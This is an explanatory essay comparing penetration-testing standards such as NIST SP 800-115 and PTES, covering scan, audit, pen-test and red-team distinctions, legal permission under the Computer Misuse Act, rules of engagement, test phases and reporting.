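# Penetration-testing standards compared: NIST SP 800-115, PTES, PCI DSS, CBEST and TIBER-EU, and their lessons for testing AI systems

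## What a penetration test is and what a standard for it can fix

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system by exploiting its weaknesses. An organisation commissions one, usually from an outside firm, to learn what a real attacker could do before one does it. The testers use criminals' tools and techniques, often on live production systems, which the organisation and its customers are using at the time. Afterwards they report how they got in and what would have stopped them. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the exercise to a health check at the doctor's. The comparison fits the purpose better than the method, since a tester deliberately does some of the harm, under control, to prove that it can happen.

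Five documents shape how such tests are agreed, run and reported. They come from a US government institute, a group of working testers, the payment-card industry, the Bank of England and the central banks of the euro area. They differ on whether anyone has to follow them. Much of what they cover also matters for adversarial evaluation of AI systems, where testers try to make a system fail, cause harm or show a dangerous capability.

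### One server, four kinds of check

Suppose a company runs its customer website on a server with an outdated piece of purchased software that handles file uploads. The installed version has a publicly known flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the server. A configuration file on the same server holds the password to the customer database.

A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known weaknesses that does not exploit them. The tool reads the component's version number, matches it against a database of published flaws and reports the component, flaw, severity and recommended update on one line of output, which may be one of two hundred. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, warn that scanners raise many false alarms and may rate weaknesses individually as low risk when an attacker could combine them to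 serious effect. The scan will probably miss the password file, because no database of published flaws has an entry for it.

An auditor reads the company's patching policy, software inventory and server logs, and reports that the policy requires updates within thirty days, that nobody applied this one, and that the component is missing from the inventory. These findings explain why the flaw is there, which a break-in would not. Scarfone and colleagues, who call this kind of work examination, consider it more likely than testing to find weaknesses in policy and configuration. Reading documents also poses almost no risk to the server. But an audit cannot show whether the flaw would let anyone in.

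The penetration tester finds out whether an attack works by trying it. She uploads a crafted file, gets her commands to run, reads the configuration file, logs in to the database and stops there, keeping one harmless record as evidence. The most important part of her report is the route, which shows how an outdated component and a carelessly stored password can together lead to the loss of every customer record. Most penetration tests involve looking for such combinations, according to Scarfone and colleagues. They also caution that a test can damage a system or make it unavailable, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

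A red team test is a covert, goal-directed attack that also tests whether the defenders detect it and respond. The team gets a goal, such as copying the customer records, and the company's defenders (the blue team) do not know about the test. The attackers may send a convincing email to someone in the call centre and never look at the web server. Their report covers whether and how they reached the goal, whether and when the defenders noticed, and how the defenders responded. The outdated component may well go undiscovered, because the team is not trying to find every weakness. Stealth also makes the test more expensive, because the team has to slow its scans to avoid notice. When the team bases its scenarios on intelligence about attackers likely to target that organisation, the exercise is a threat-led penetration test (TLPT).

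Firms and clients use these labels much less consistently. For *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr (2016) interviewed 54 people, nearly all in the UK, from firms that sell tests, clients that buy them, and bodies that set requirements for both. Some firms sold "penetration tests" in which they exploited nothing by default and instead judged how likely an attack was to succeed. Some clients forbade exploitation but gave the testers a login to the server so they could continue as if it had worked. One client described the reports as "often basically a Nessus output in PDF format" (Nessus is a common scanning tool). Eighteen of the 32 providers and five of the 15 clients wanted consistent terminology, though the interviewers did not have time to ask everyone.

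Exploitation is the most useful way to distinguish a penetration test from a scan, because it determines what the testers can prove. If nobody runs the exploit, the claim that an outsider could reach the customer database may be a good judgement, but it is unproven.

### What the testers know beforehand

A client also decides how much to tell the testers. In black-box testing, the testers get little more than a range of internet addresses and collect the rest from public sources. In grey-box testing, they might have an ordinary user's login and an outline of the network. In white-box testing, they get network diagrams, configurations and sometimes the source code.

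A black-box test is less realistic than it looks, because a criminal can spend months on reconnaissance and a tester with a five-day contract cannot. In *Penetration Testing*, its guidance for the UK universities and colleges it serves, Jisc reminds clients that they will pay testers by the hour to discover information the client could have handed over, and it considers white-box testing often the better value per hour. In the example, a black-box tester might spend three of her five days mapping the company's addresses and never reach the upload component, whereas a white-box tester could read the component's version number on the first morning.

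A white-box test, in which testers have full knowledge of the system, can show that a way in exists but not how hard it would be for an outsider to find. Partial knowledge suits the narrower question of how far a disgruntled employee, or a thief with one stolen password, could get. Where a client wants the same people to run both an outside and an inside test, Scarfone and colleagues put the outside test first, so that the testers do not carry inside information into it. Knowles and colleagues found that the tests UK providers proposed to clients were almost wholly white-box, which suggests that the providers mostly favoured thoroughness.

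What the testers know is separate from what the client's own staff know, though the terms make the two easy to confuse. Scarfone and colleagues use "white hat" for a test that the IT staff know about and "black hat" for one that only upper management has approved. Radack (2008) writes in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a short summary of the same guide, that the open test is cheaper and less risky, while the covert one is a better indication of the organisation's everyday security. Either kind of test can be run with any level of tester knowledge, so a red team can work covertly even with full network diagrams.

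### Why permission comes first

Uploading the crafted file, reading the password and opening the database are crimes unless someone entitled to authorise them has agreed. Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. It rises to five years if the intruder intends to commit a further serious offence, and to ten for intentionally or recklessly impairing a computer's operation through an unauthorised act. The maximum is fourteen years for unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, and life in the gravest cases. Obtaining a hacking program to use in such an offence is also a crime.

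An intruder can commit the section 1 offence whether they meant to steal from the company or to warn it. The offence depends on whether the access was authorised, which section 17 defines narrowly. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control it, or has consent "to access by him of the kind in question" from someone who is so entitled.

Each part of that phrase matters in practice. If a hosting firm controls access to the server, the company's signature may not be enough. If the company agreed to a test of its website, logging in to the database behind it may count as a different kind of access. This is why testers and clients draw up rules of engagement, a written agreement on what the testers may do, to which systems, when, with whose permission, and when they must stop. The scope is the part that lists the systems, people and actions the test may include.

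Providers check ownership more casually than the law would suggest. Most of those Knowles and colleagues interviewed had the client sign a statement that it had legal authority over the systems in scope, and asked for no further proof; one said it was "too time-consuming to check it all". They were stricter about cloud services and often demanded written confirmation from the cloud company. Testers still regularly found undisclosed third-party systems, especially mail servers, once work had begun, and missing permission from the owners was a common cause of delay. Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to use public registration records to check that the internet addresses on their list belong to the client. A tester who honestly relied on a client's false assurance would probably have a defence, since the prosecution must show that she knew she had no authority, but the third party's system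 would still have been attacked.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 likewise includes offences of accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. Work across borders can fall under several such laws at once. The UK Act applies to a tester in Britain who attacks a computer abroad and to one abroad who attacks a computer in Britain. UK providers told Knowles and colleagues that they knew little about foreign law and tended to leave that risk with the client. One small firm turned down American work because it did not know how well protected it would be.

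### Five kinds of authority

People in the trade loosely call all five documents standards. Strictly, a standard comes from a national or international standards body, such as the British Standards Institution, which took part in the Knowles study. In 2016 Knowles and colleagues knew of no formal standard for penetration-testing method, published or in preparation. Each of the five documents does record an agreed way of working for many parties to use repeatedly, but the consequences of ignoring it differ from one document to another.

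NIST SP 800-115, the 2008 guide by Scarfone and colleagues, is voluntary for everyone outside the US federal government, so a private company can ignore it without consequence. Federal agencies must by law test their security at least once a year, but the guide still leaves the choice of technique to them.

A community standard's authority comes almost entirely from its writers' reputation. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *FAQ* says that practitioners began the project after a discussion in early 2009 about whether penetration testing had any value, and that they wanted to set a baseline buyers can demand. The standard binds a testing firm only if a client writes it into the contract.

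PCI DSS, the card industry's rules, is a contractual obligation for businesses that handle card payments. Breaking the rules can lead to fines, although in most places it is not illegal.

Firms have reason to follow a supervisory framework such as the Bank of England's CBEST because they have an ongoing relationship with the regulator that oversees them. A bank can refuse the test, but it has to consider how its supervisor will view the refusal. Binding law removes that choice for the firms it covers, as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does for threat-led tests of financial firms.

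A document can also gain force when another document cites it. PCI DSS treats SP 800-115 as accepted good practice, and one UK tester told Knowles and colleagues that the guide had become prominent for this reason, but called it "old and invalid". A merchant may therefore encounter a voluntary guide from 2008 as part of a contractual duty.

### What a standard can fix

Whatever its authority, a document of this sort has only so many things to settle:

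- Who must test, and how often. Scarfone and colleagues thought once a year might be enough, given the cost and the risk to systems.
- The scope. Strict rules can backfire here. Clients under CHECK, the NCSC's scheme for public bodies and critical infrastructure, told Knowles and colleagues that their peers deliberately narrowed the scope because findings counted against them.
- Permission: who signs, what proof the owners of third-party systems must give, and who can halt the test.
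- The method, from a bare sequence of phases down to particular tools.
- The testers' competence, through examinations, references or years of practice. CREST, a UK industry body, sets its certified-tester examination at a level that it estimates to need 10,000 hours of experience.
- The report, including how testers score the severity of what they find. Clients had trouble comparing one provider with another, or one year with the next, because scoring differed so much.
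- Follow-up: who repairs what, by when, and who checks the repair. Providers complained that clients fix the single flaw in the report and leave its cause alone. In the example, that would mean updating the upload component and leaving both the password file and the faulty inventory as they were.

Testers resist rules on method more than any others. None of the 32 providers in the interviews followed a single published method. Sixteen mentioned guidance from the Open Web Application Security Project, six mentioned the Penetration Testing Execution Standard and three mentioned NIST. One described its approach as "a combination of everybody's". They wanted the freedom to fit a test to the client, which is a fair reason, though that freedom also protects what each firm sells as its own. Knowles and colleagues accepted much of the argument and recommended standardising what comes before and after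 the attack: the terminology, the reports and the way auditors use the results. Their evidence is a decade old and almost entirely British, but it gives a reason to look first at what each document requires before and after the attack.

The five documents and their dates:

- NIST SP 800-115 (September 2008): a US government guide to security testing, voluntary outside federal agencies.
- Penetration Testing Execution Standard, or PTES (begun in early 2009): practitioners' own minimum for a competent test.
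- Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS (first version 2004, version 3.0 in 2013, revised since): contractual rules for businesses that handle card payments.
- CBEST (2014): the Bank of England's framework for intelligence-led tests of financial firms.
- TIBER-EU (2018, aligned with DORA in 2025): the Eurosystem's framework for threat-led tests.

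## NIST SP 800-115 (2008): a general guide to security testing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidelines for the rest of the US federal government. It published SP 800-115 in September 2008 to replace SP 800-42, a nearly five-year-old guide to network testing. Two of the four authors worked at NIST and two at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. The guide is for federal agencies but does not cover national security systems. It is free of copyright.

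Scarfone and colleagues give an overview of testing techniques rather than a complete testing programme. For full methodologies, they refer readers to sources such as NIST's procedures for assessing security controls (SP 800-53A) and the *Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*. They add in a footnote that NIST does not endorse one methodology over another, so an organisation can adopt one or combine several.

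The guide is now eighteen years old. Its entry in NIST's online catalogue has no notice that it has been revised or withdrawn. NIST does retire outdated guides, and in 2018 it announced that it was withdrawing eleven, including its advice on securing Windows 2000 and Windows XP.

SP 800-115 has outlasted those guides, but some of it is just as dated. One appendix describes two "live CDs", discs that start a computer with a complete set of attack tools. The first is BackTrack 3.0, the forerunner of today's Kali Linux. The second, Knoppix STD, dates from 2004, and its creator had already abandoned it when the guide came out. In another appendix, Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations to dial their own telephone numbers at least once a year to look for unauthorised modems. They give custom web applications less than two pages, even though they saw that attackers were turning to such applications.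 The advice on planning, permission and reporting is much less dated because it depends little on particular tools.

### Methods, phases and techniques

The guide defines an assessment as determining how well a computer, network, procedure or person meets specific security objectives. Assessors can use three methods. Testing means running something under set conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Examination is the kind of work the auditor does in the website example, and interviewing means asking people questions. The guide deals almost entirely with testing and examination.

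NIST SP 800-115 divides a security assessment into three phases. In planning, the organisation decides which assets to assess, which threats to consider and how to carry out the assessment. In execution, the assessors look for vulnerabilities and confirm them where appropriate. In post-execution, they trace the causes, recommend repairs and write the report. One practical reason for the division, according to Scarfone and colleagues, is that the breaks between phases are natural points for staff to hand over the work.

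They sort the techniques into three groups, with rising risk to the systems under test:

- Review techniques carry minimal risk. Assessors read policies, logs, firewall rules and configurations, capture network traffic, and check whether important files have changed.
- Target identification and analysis carries moderate risk. Assessors, mostly using automated tools, find active machines, the services running on them, known vulnerabilities and unauthorised wireless devices.
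- Target vulnerability validation carries high risk. It includes password cracking, penetration testing and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information that helps an attacker.

NIST SP 800-115 outlines a few sequences of techniques, because no single technique can fully assess a system's security. An organisation that wants to keep risk low might review its documents and settings and then scan its networks, without exploiting any weaknesses it finds. One that wants to know whether it would notice an outside attack might commission an external penetration test and then check whether its logs recorded it.

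The guide also leaves open whether to test the live production system or a copy. A copy is safer if a technique could crash the system or expose personal data, but copies usually differ from the original in ways that hide vulnerabilities. Individual agencies can decide for themselves. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the US government, decided in 2012 that its penetration tests must run against production environments so that they reflect the real risks, according to the change record in GSA's *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024).

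### The four stages of a penetration test

NIST SP 800-115 divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and presents this as one acceptable division among many. During planning, before any testing begins, the parties agree on the rules, set goals and record management's approval.

In the first part of discovery, the tester gathers information. In the earlier example of the company website, she would look up who registered the company's internet addresses, collect employees' names from its web pages, and scan the server to see which services respond. She would also note the version numbers that many services send when someone connects. Some testers also search the rubbish for passwords on paper. In the second part, the tester compares what she has found with databases of known vulnerabilities and with her own experience. A scanner does this much faster, but a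 person may spot a new or obscure flaw that the scanner misses.

The attack stage consists of steps that the tester may repeat many times:

1. She tries to exploit a vulnerability. If that proves impossible, she tries another.
2. If the exploit works but gives her only limited access, she looks for a way to increase her privileges on the machine.
3. She finds out what information she could read, change or remove from there.
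4. She may install more tools, where the rules allow it, and use them to reach other systems.

She can return to discovery from any of these steps if she learns something new. In the website example, the password in the configuration file lets her investigate a database that she could not have reached from outside. Repeating this loop is how the test reveals combinations of weaknesses. It also makes the work hard to price or schedule, since nobody knows at the start how many times she will repeat it.

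SP 800-115 says testers should reproduce both the most likely attacks and the most damaging ones, including sabotage by an administrator. They can also agree to stop before any action that would do harm. Reporting takes place alongside the other stages. The parties write the plan at the beginning, and the testers keep logs and send periodic updates during the work. The final report lists the vulnerabilities, with a risk rating and advice on how to fix them.

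### What open and covert tests miss

The IT staff know about an overt test, so they can steer the testers away from fragile equipment and learn by watching them. But Scarfone and colleagues warn that administrators sometimes tighten their settings before an assessment and restore the old ones afterwards, so the report covers a configuration the organisation does not normally use. Even staff who change nothing are more alert than usual.

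A covert test deals with that problem but, like any red team test, does not examine most vulnerabilities. The testers normally break in through the most basic weakness they can find, then concentrate on how much damage an intruder could do. If their report does not mention the upload component, that is not evidence that the web server is safe.

Defenders who detect a covert test may also respond as if the attack were real. Some organisations therefore appoint a trusted third party to check whether the activity comes from the test before anyone takes countermeasures. SP 800-115 notes briefly that imitating a specific adversary requires data about that adversary. CBEST later built a framework around this idea. SP 800-115 also observes that many organisations add occasional unannounced tests to their announced ones.

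### The rules-of-engagement template

In the guide, rules of engagement set out scope, logistics, data handling and what to do in an incident, as an ordinary assessment plan does, but they also authorise acts that the organisation's own policies usually forbid, such as attacking a server. Appendix B has a template with seven headings. The last column of the table shows what the company in the website example might write under each.

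| Heading | What the parties record | Possible entry for the website test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | Purpose, boundaries, assumptions, limitations, and risks with the steps to reduce them | Find out whether an outsider can reach customer records; the main risk is a crash of the site |
| 2. Logistics | Names and contacts on both sides, schedule, places to test from, equipment and tools | Two named testers, five nights, working from their own office |
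| 3. Communication strategy | Meetings, criteria for halting, whom to call, how testing resumes | A call each morning; stop if customers cannot log in |
| 4. Target system/network | Systems the testers may attack, and an "exclude list" of those they may not | Web server and customer database; payroll system excluded |
| 5. Testing execution | Permitted and forbidden acts, any interviews or physical entry, treatment of files and data | Testers may upload files and run commands, may keep one harmless record, and must remove their files |
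| 6. Reporting | Which reports are due, how often, and their minimum contents | Daily status notes and a final report with recommended repairs |
| 7. Signature page | Signatures of those accountable for the test | Leader of the test team and the company's chief information officer |

The template's signature requirements leave a serious legal gap. Scarfone and colleagues explain elsewhere in the guide that a third party hosting any of the systems must usually consent in writing too. But the signature page requires, at minimum, only the test team's leader and the organisation's senior management to sign. A company that copied the template without reading the rest of the guide could therefore test a hosting firm's equipment without that firm's written consent.

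Otherwise the template works mainly as a list of questions. It contains no standard criteria for halting a test, no minimum test length and no acts that are always forbidden, so two organisations can both complete it and end up with very different tests. NIST SP 800-115 does call for precision in whatever the parties write, and for prohibited activities to be worded unambiguously. It also suggests a separate memorandum of one or two pages that a tester can show to a system's owner or user as proof of permission.

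### Incidents and data during the test

During a test, the testers may break something or a real attacker may appear. NIST SP 800-115 recommends that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, whom to inform, and who can allow testing to restart. If an incident occurs, the testers should stop until the organisation has dealt with it and approved resuming, though in many cases only testing of the affected systems needs to pause. Testers who find an intruder, or traces of one, should report it immediately and leave the affected systems alone during the response.

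The organisation needs good records to tell testers from intruders. The plan lists the internet addresses the testers will use, and each tester logs the date and time, the machine attacked, the tool, the command and who ran it. SP 800-115 recommends software that records every keystroke, though it will miss mouse clicks. The same log protects the testers if someone blames them for an unrelated crash. For a covert test, the plan must also set out what happens when the defenders raise the alarm, so that they do not report a breach to outside bodies.

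By the end of a test, the testers hold what amounts to instructions for breaking into the organisation. SP 800-115 therefore asks them to encrypt this material, store it apart from everyday networks and limit access to those who need it. It also advises travelling testers to lock mobile devices in the hotel safe. Because recovery tools can restore deleted files, testers have to overwrite the data, use stronger erasure methods or physically destroy the storage. Some organisations bar outside testers from keeping any data after the final report, and someone from the organisation should then check that the testers have erased it.

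### From findings to repairs

The guide's most useful advice on reporting is to explain the cause of each finding as well as how to fix it. Scarfone and colleagues list common causes, such as slow patching, inconsistent settings on similar machines, poor training, and unenforced policies. In the website example, the company would have to install the update and also fix the process that left the component out of the inventory.

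SP 800-115 is less definite about how to rate severity. It refers testers to NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which scores published flaws on a common scale, but warns against accepting a scanner's rating without thought. For example, a scanner might give a file server a moderate rating because it would send any passwords unencrypted, even though the server is open to the public and uses no passwords. The tester's own judgement will often be more accurate, but it adds to the differences in scoring that clients complained about to Knowles and colleagues.

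The organisation then records the findings in a "plan of action and milestones", the federal form of a remediation plan. It tries each repair on a test system, gets approval from those who control changes, carries out the repair and verifies it, keeping the plan up to date throughout. To verify a repair, it can audit the system, test it again or have the responsible staff sign a statement of what they did. The signed statement is the cheapest and least reliable option. A retest can confirm the repairs only if the testers repeat the original test exactly, which is a good reason to keep the detailed log.

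### How the guide gains force

Federal agencies' duty to run penetration tests comes through another NIST publication, SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. As Radack explains, agencies must choose controls from this catalogue to meet federal minimum requirements. The current edition is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which NIST last updated with a minor release in August 2025.

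Penetration testing is control CA-8. In Cloudaware's *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, a vendor's copy of the control, it is a single sentence requiring the organisation to test the systems it defines, at a frequency it defines. NIST's accompanying discussion, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, adds that all parties agree the rules of engagement before testing begins and match them to the techniques they expect adversaries to use. The control doesn't include a test method, but SP 800-115 can provide one, as it does for merchants who follow PCI DSS.

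An enhancement to CA-8 requires independent testers, who must have no actual or perceived conflict of interest over the development, operation or management of the system (STIG Viewer, *Independent Penetration Testing Agent or Team*). This is stricter than the 2008 guide, in which Scarfone and colleagues only ask organisations to be mindful of conflicts, such as one person both assessing a system and fixing the problems found.

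Cloud companies that want federal customers meet these controls through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which certifies their services for government use. FedRAMP first issued separate guidance on penetration tests in 2015. The third version (FedRAMP, 2022) contained requirements for planning the test, the routes of attack and the report. A draft fourth version (FedRAMP, 2024) added red team requirements.

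The programme has since changed its approach. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), part of a consolidated set of rules launched that June, says cloud providers must look for vulnerabilities "systematically, persistently, and promptly". It lists penetration testing as one example of a suitable technique, alongside scanning, threat intelligence and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). The rule becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

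Elevate, a consultancy that advises cloud providers, argues in *FedRAMP Penetration Testing* that an annual test is now only the minimum and that providers should also test after significant changes. Elevate still treats penetration testing as compulsory. A list of examples is weak support for that, since a provider could claim to have chosen other techniques from it. CA-8 itself is better support. In a preview of the rules, a change dated 13 October 2026 explicitly links the detection rule to CA-8 and its enhancements for independent testers and red team exercises.

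## PTES (2009 to 2014): practitioners define a minimum for their trade

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) came mostly from working testers who thought many of their competitors were selling something else as penetration testing. Chris Nickerson, who ran the consultancy Lares, told Infosec Institute for *Standards for Penetration Testing* that he had seen hundreds of "penetration test" reports that were only a scan. In November 2010, while working through another such report for a client, he emailed testers who had complained about the same problem for years and asked them to help fix it, and they all agreed.

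The founders date the project to early 2009, so Nickerson's email probably prompted people in a long-running argument to form a drafting group. The project started with about six people, according to the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's FAQ. In *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) Alpha Released*, Kennedy (2011) recalls about twenty people meeting at ShmooCon, a security conference. David Kennedy had worked as a consultant and in-house, and thought most of the tests he had seen were worth little or nothing.

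In March 2011 the group released an alpha version as a mind map, a branching diagram of headings. DerbyCon's *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) Panel* (2011) promised an alpha version again that September, so the label seems to have covered more than one draft. The group published the full text on a public wiki. PTES's overview, *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard*, calls it version 1.0 and says version 2.0 is "in the works soon". Fluid Attacks' *PTES*, a security vendor's reference page, cites a version 1.1 from 2014. The Art of Service's *Penetration Testing Execution Standard*, a commercial compliance guide, labels the 2014 text 1.0 and notes that nobody has published a version 2.0.

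Some colleagues doubted PTES from the start. Pete Herzog, who managed the *Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*, told Infosec Institute that a prescribed method attracts newcomers who do only the minimum. He said it also lets testers declare a client secure if they try everything on the list and fail to get in. Rob Havelt of the security company Trustwave had contributed to PTES, but said he would campaign against it if it became a compulsory checklist.

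PTES partly avoided this by moving the technical instructions into a separate guide. Nickerson had criticised NIST SP 800-115 for being vague about how to test, yet the main text of PTES does not explain how to carry out an attack either. It sets out seven stages of work, each supplying something the next one needs.

### Pre-engagement: price, time and scope

PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* recommends separate meetings for the scope, the rules of engagement and the cost. It goes beyond the NIST template with practical advice, much of it about how a testing firm can avoid losing money.

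PTES advises against charging a flat rate per internet address. A client who offers $100,000 for a test of 100 addresses is paying $1,000 per address. At that rate, a test of one business-critical application at a single address would also earn $1,000, though it takes far more work than most addresses do. A firm that accepts such a price has a reason to do an incomplete job.

Testers estimate time from experience or from the emails and scan logs of similar jobs, then add 20 per cent as padding. Suppose a tester who charges $1,500 a day estimates on this basis that the company website in the earlier example will take five days. With padding, she quotes six days and $9,000 instead of five days and $7,500. If the site is down for a day, she still has five days for the test. Without padding, she would have to cut the test to four days or work a sixth day unpaid, which would reduce her rate to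 $1,250 a day.

If a tester adds 20 per cent to a five-day estimate and nothing goes wrong, she has a spare day. PTES considers it extremely unethical to bill for time not worked, so she has to give the client something extra, such as walking its staff through the break-in or retrying a flaw she couldn't exploit. PTES gives no data to support the 20 per cent figure, and it protects short jobs poorly, because one lost day uses up all the padding on a five-day test, while a fifty-day test could lose ten.

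Questionnaires help the firm make its estimate. For a web application, the tester asks how many login systems and pages it has and whether the source code is available. For a break-in at an office, she asks whether the guards are armed and may use force. The questions for system administrators cover fragile machines, equipment the client does not own, and when anyone last restored the backups. If the client's answers show that it isn't ready for a penetration test, PTES recommends a vulnerability analysis first. The founders accepted scans as long as they weren't sold as penetration tests.

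According to PTES, scope creep, where a client keeps adding work, can put a testing firm out of business. PTES recommends that the contract set an end date and an hourly fee for extra work, which should not begin until both sides have signed a written description of it. Retesting also needs a deadline, because a client may hold back payment until it is finished.

### Pre-engagement: permission and limits

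PTES makes testers responsible for checking that every target belongs to the client. They should ask who owns the mail server, the firewall and the hardware behind the website. They should also validate the address ranges before attacking, since a wrong address might belong to a hospital. Each tester must also check the law wherever the servers are, and should not assume that the firm's lawyers have done so or that the firm will take the blame.

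The testers need a cloud provider's consent and a security contact there in case they find a flaw that affects other customers. They should also review the internet provider's terms, because the provider may block traffic that looks malicious. If the client pays an outside company to monitor its security, the testers don't have to tell that company about the test when they want to measure its response, but they do have to tell it if they will attack equipment it owns.

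PTES requires written approval for each social engineering pretext, the false story a tester uses. It notes that real attackers succeed with pornography, Viagra and free iPods, which an employer may not want in its staff's inboxes. Testers also need to discuss denial-of-service tests, which try to overload a system, with the client beforehand. If the client is worried about availability, the tests should run on an identical copy of the production system.

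For emergencies, the parties share a list of all the testers, their manager, two technical contacts at each target organisation, and two technical contacts and one senior manager at the customer. Each person gives two ways to reach them at any hour. In the website example, the customer is also the target, so the company would need to name only three people.

Testers often have to prove that they reached sensitive data, but without looking at the data itself. PTES suggests a screenshot of the database's structure or the file permissions. If testers come across illegal material such as child abuse images, they must tell the police first and then the customer, and take no instructions from the customer. They encrypt all their evidence, clean their machines between jobs and never use one client's report as a template for another's.

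Finally, the client must sign a Permission to Test document before testing begins. It states the scope, acknowledges that testing can make systems unstable, and frees the tester from liability for crashes. The waiver favors the tester, who promises only to take due care, so a client may reasonably want to negotiate it.

### Intelligence gathering and its three levels

Once the testers have a list of targets, a goal and a set of rules, they research the organisation in PTES's *Intelligence Gathering* phase to find ways in through its computers, buildings or people. A job advertisement for a Solaris administrator, for example, reveals which operating system the company runs. In passive gathering, testers use only information that third parties hold, so the target cannot notice them, but the information may be out of date. Semi-passive gathering looks like ordinary internet traffic. Active gathering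 includes full scans, which the target ought to detect.

How much of this a client needs depends on who might attack it, so the drafters defined three levels:

- Level 1, "compliance driven", comes almost entirely from automated tools. It suits a company that must satisfy a rule such as PCI DSS, and the drafters call it the bare minimum for claiming to have gathered intelligence at all.
- Level 2, "best practice", adds some manual analysis and a good understanding of the business. Their example is a manufacturer that must comply with PCI DSS but is also buying smaller companies and thinking about its long-term security.
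- Level 3, "state sponsored", adds a great deal of manual work, such as cultivating relationships on social networks. Their example is an army red team attacking part of its own army's network in a foreign country.

PTES tags individual techniques with these levels so that a client can order a test of a given intensity and know roughly what it will include. The tags don't always match the definitions. For instance, physical locations are at level 1, but the entry requires a full list of cameras, fences and guard posts, which an automated tool is unlikely to provide. Version 2.0 was meant to define levels for every stage. Without it, a client can specify the intensity of the research but not of the attack that follows.

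### From threat model to break-in

Testers use the research to build a threat model, a documented judgement about what attackers would want and who they might be. PTES's *Threat Modeling* requires every test to cover business assets, business processes, groups of likely attackers, and those groups' capabilities. Testers can use any model that is consistent and gives the same results when reapplied.

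PTES gives the example of a client who asks for a test of its customer-management application. The testers discover that the same database server holds the personnel records. Some attackers with no interest in the customers might well want those records, so the list of likely attackers changes. PTES testers mostly have to rely on public sources and interviews with the client to identify likely attackers.

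Once the testers have identified the important assets and likely attackers, they look for flaws. PTES's *Vulnerability Analysis* requires them to check their coverage by asking whether every machine was switched on during the scan and whether the scanner logged in. They should also verify findings by hand. A system can look worse than it is if two tools report the same flaw, or better than it is if the testers lump findings into a top-ten list. The testers record possible attack routes in a branching diagram called an attack tree, which they update as they learn more.

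In the website example, the tester would confirm the version of the upload component, try the exploit on a replica in her own lab and mark the server as a promising way in. For the next stage, *Exploitation*, PTES recommends a "precision strike" on the targets with the best combination of likely success and serious impact, rather than trying every available exploit. It does allow a noisy attack at the end to see whether the defenders respond.

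PTES also calls for testers to remain undetected where possible. It lists six activities, from information gathering to removing data, for which testers can measure the client's ability to detect and respond. These features make a PTES test resemble a red team test, so a client that wants a thorough inventory of weaknesses should say so during scoping.

### After the break-in

Once inside, the testers work out what the captured machine is worth, judging by the data on it and the access it gives to other systems. The web server in the example is valuable mainly because of the database password in its configuration file. PTES's *Post Exploitation* sets rules for this stage that are stricter than anything in the earlier ones:

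- Testers may not alter services the client considers critical without prior agreement. They document every change, reverse it where possible and list any they could not reverse.
- A backdoor, which lets the tester return later, must require a login or connect only to a known system under the tester's control, so that a criminal cannot use it.
- Testers may use employees' private data to get further only if company policy says that the company owns all data on its systems and that connecting to its network counts as consent to a search. The client must also confirm that all employees have read the policy.
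- They may not clear logs without authorisation. If they find signs of an earlier break-in, they give the client their own logs with a digital fingerprint that would reveal tampering.
- They mask passwords in the report. Once the client accepts it, they destroy the data and provide proof.

Testers also try to move data out of the organisation to see whether anyone notices. This can conflict with another rule, which forbids copying legally regulated data to the testers' own systems. Using made-up records would satisfy both. Afterwards the testers remove their tools, accounts and backdoors. Their log of what they did and their proof of what an attacker could have taken then serve as evidence for the report.

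### A report for two audiences

PTES's *Reporting* divides the report into an executive summary and a technical report. The summary gives the people who oversee security the purpose of the test, the overall result, the risk score, the main causes and a prioritised plan of repairs. The technical report describes the whole attack, including the machines the testers failed to exploit and the defences that worked. Readers can therefore see what the testers tried as well as what they found, which a scan presented as a penetration test would not show.

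PTES states that the root cause of a flaw is "never a patch" and, like NIST SP 800-115, calls for the report to identify the failed process behind it.

The risk rating is less convincing. In the sample summary, the client scores seven, or "elevated", because of one high-risk flaw (a default password on the public website), several medium-risk ones and a successful attack. The technical report supports the score with estimates of how often incidents are likely, given the attackers' ability and the strength of the defences, and how much each would cost. But PTES has no formula for turning these estimates into a score, and the tester chooses the scoring method during pre-engagement. Two competent firms could therefore give the same company different scores, which is the problem clients described to Knowles and colleagues.

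### Unfinished and still in use

Nobody has finished editing the text. In the passage on recording keystrokes, a drafter asks whether it is lawful to capture private chats, ending "anyone know?", and someone has added an answer below. A paragraph in the threat-modelling section breaks off mid-sentence, and the examples of exploits concern Windows XP. These flaws are in an unofficial copy of the wiki, whose *Media* page (2016) carries a ten-year-old copyright notice. *What is the Penetration Testing Execution Standard?*, by the testing firm Triaxiom Security, calls the method "fairly dated".

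PTES also has no examination, no register of approved firms and no procedure for complaints, unlike the accreditation that CBEST requires of its testers. Any firm can claim to follow it. The practice that provoked PTES has continued. In interviews for Lancaster University's *Ethical hacking industry needs greater professional standards*, testing firms still complained about rivals' vulnerability assessments "badged as penetration tests". Bos (2025), in *Apples, Pears, and Oranges*, describes firms that run a few automated scans and fill in a template. He contrasts them with his own employer, TrustedSec, which says it adheres to PTES. Kennedy, one of the standard's founders, is TrustedSec's chief executive, so this is hardly independent evidence of the standard's influence.

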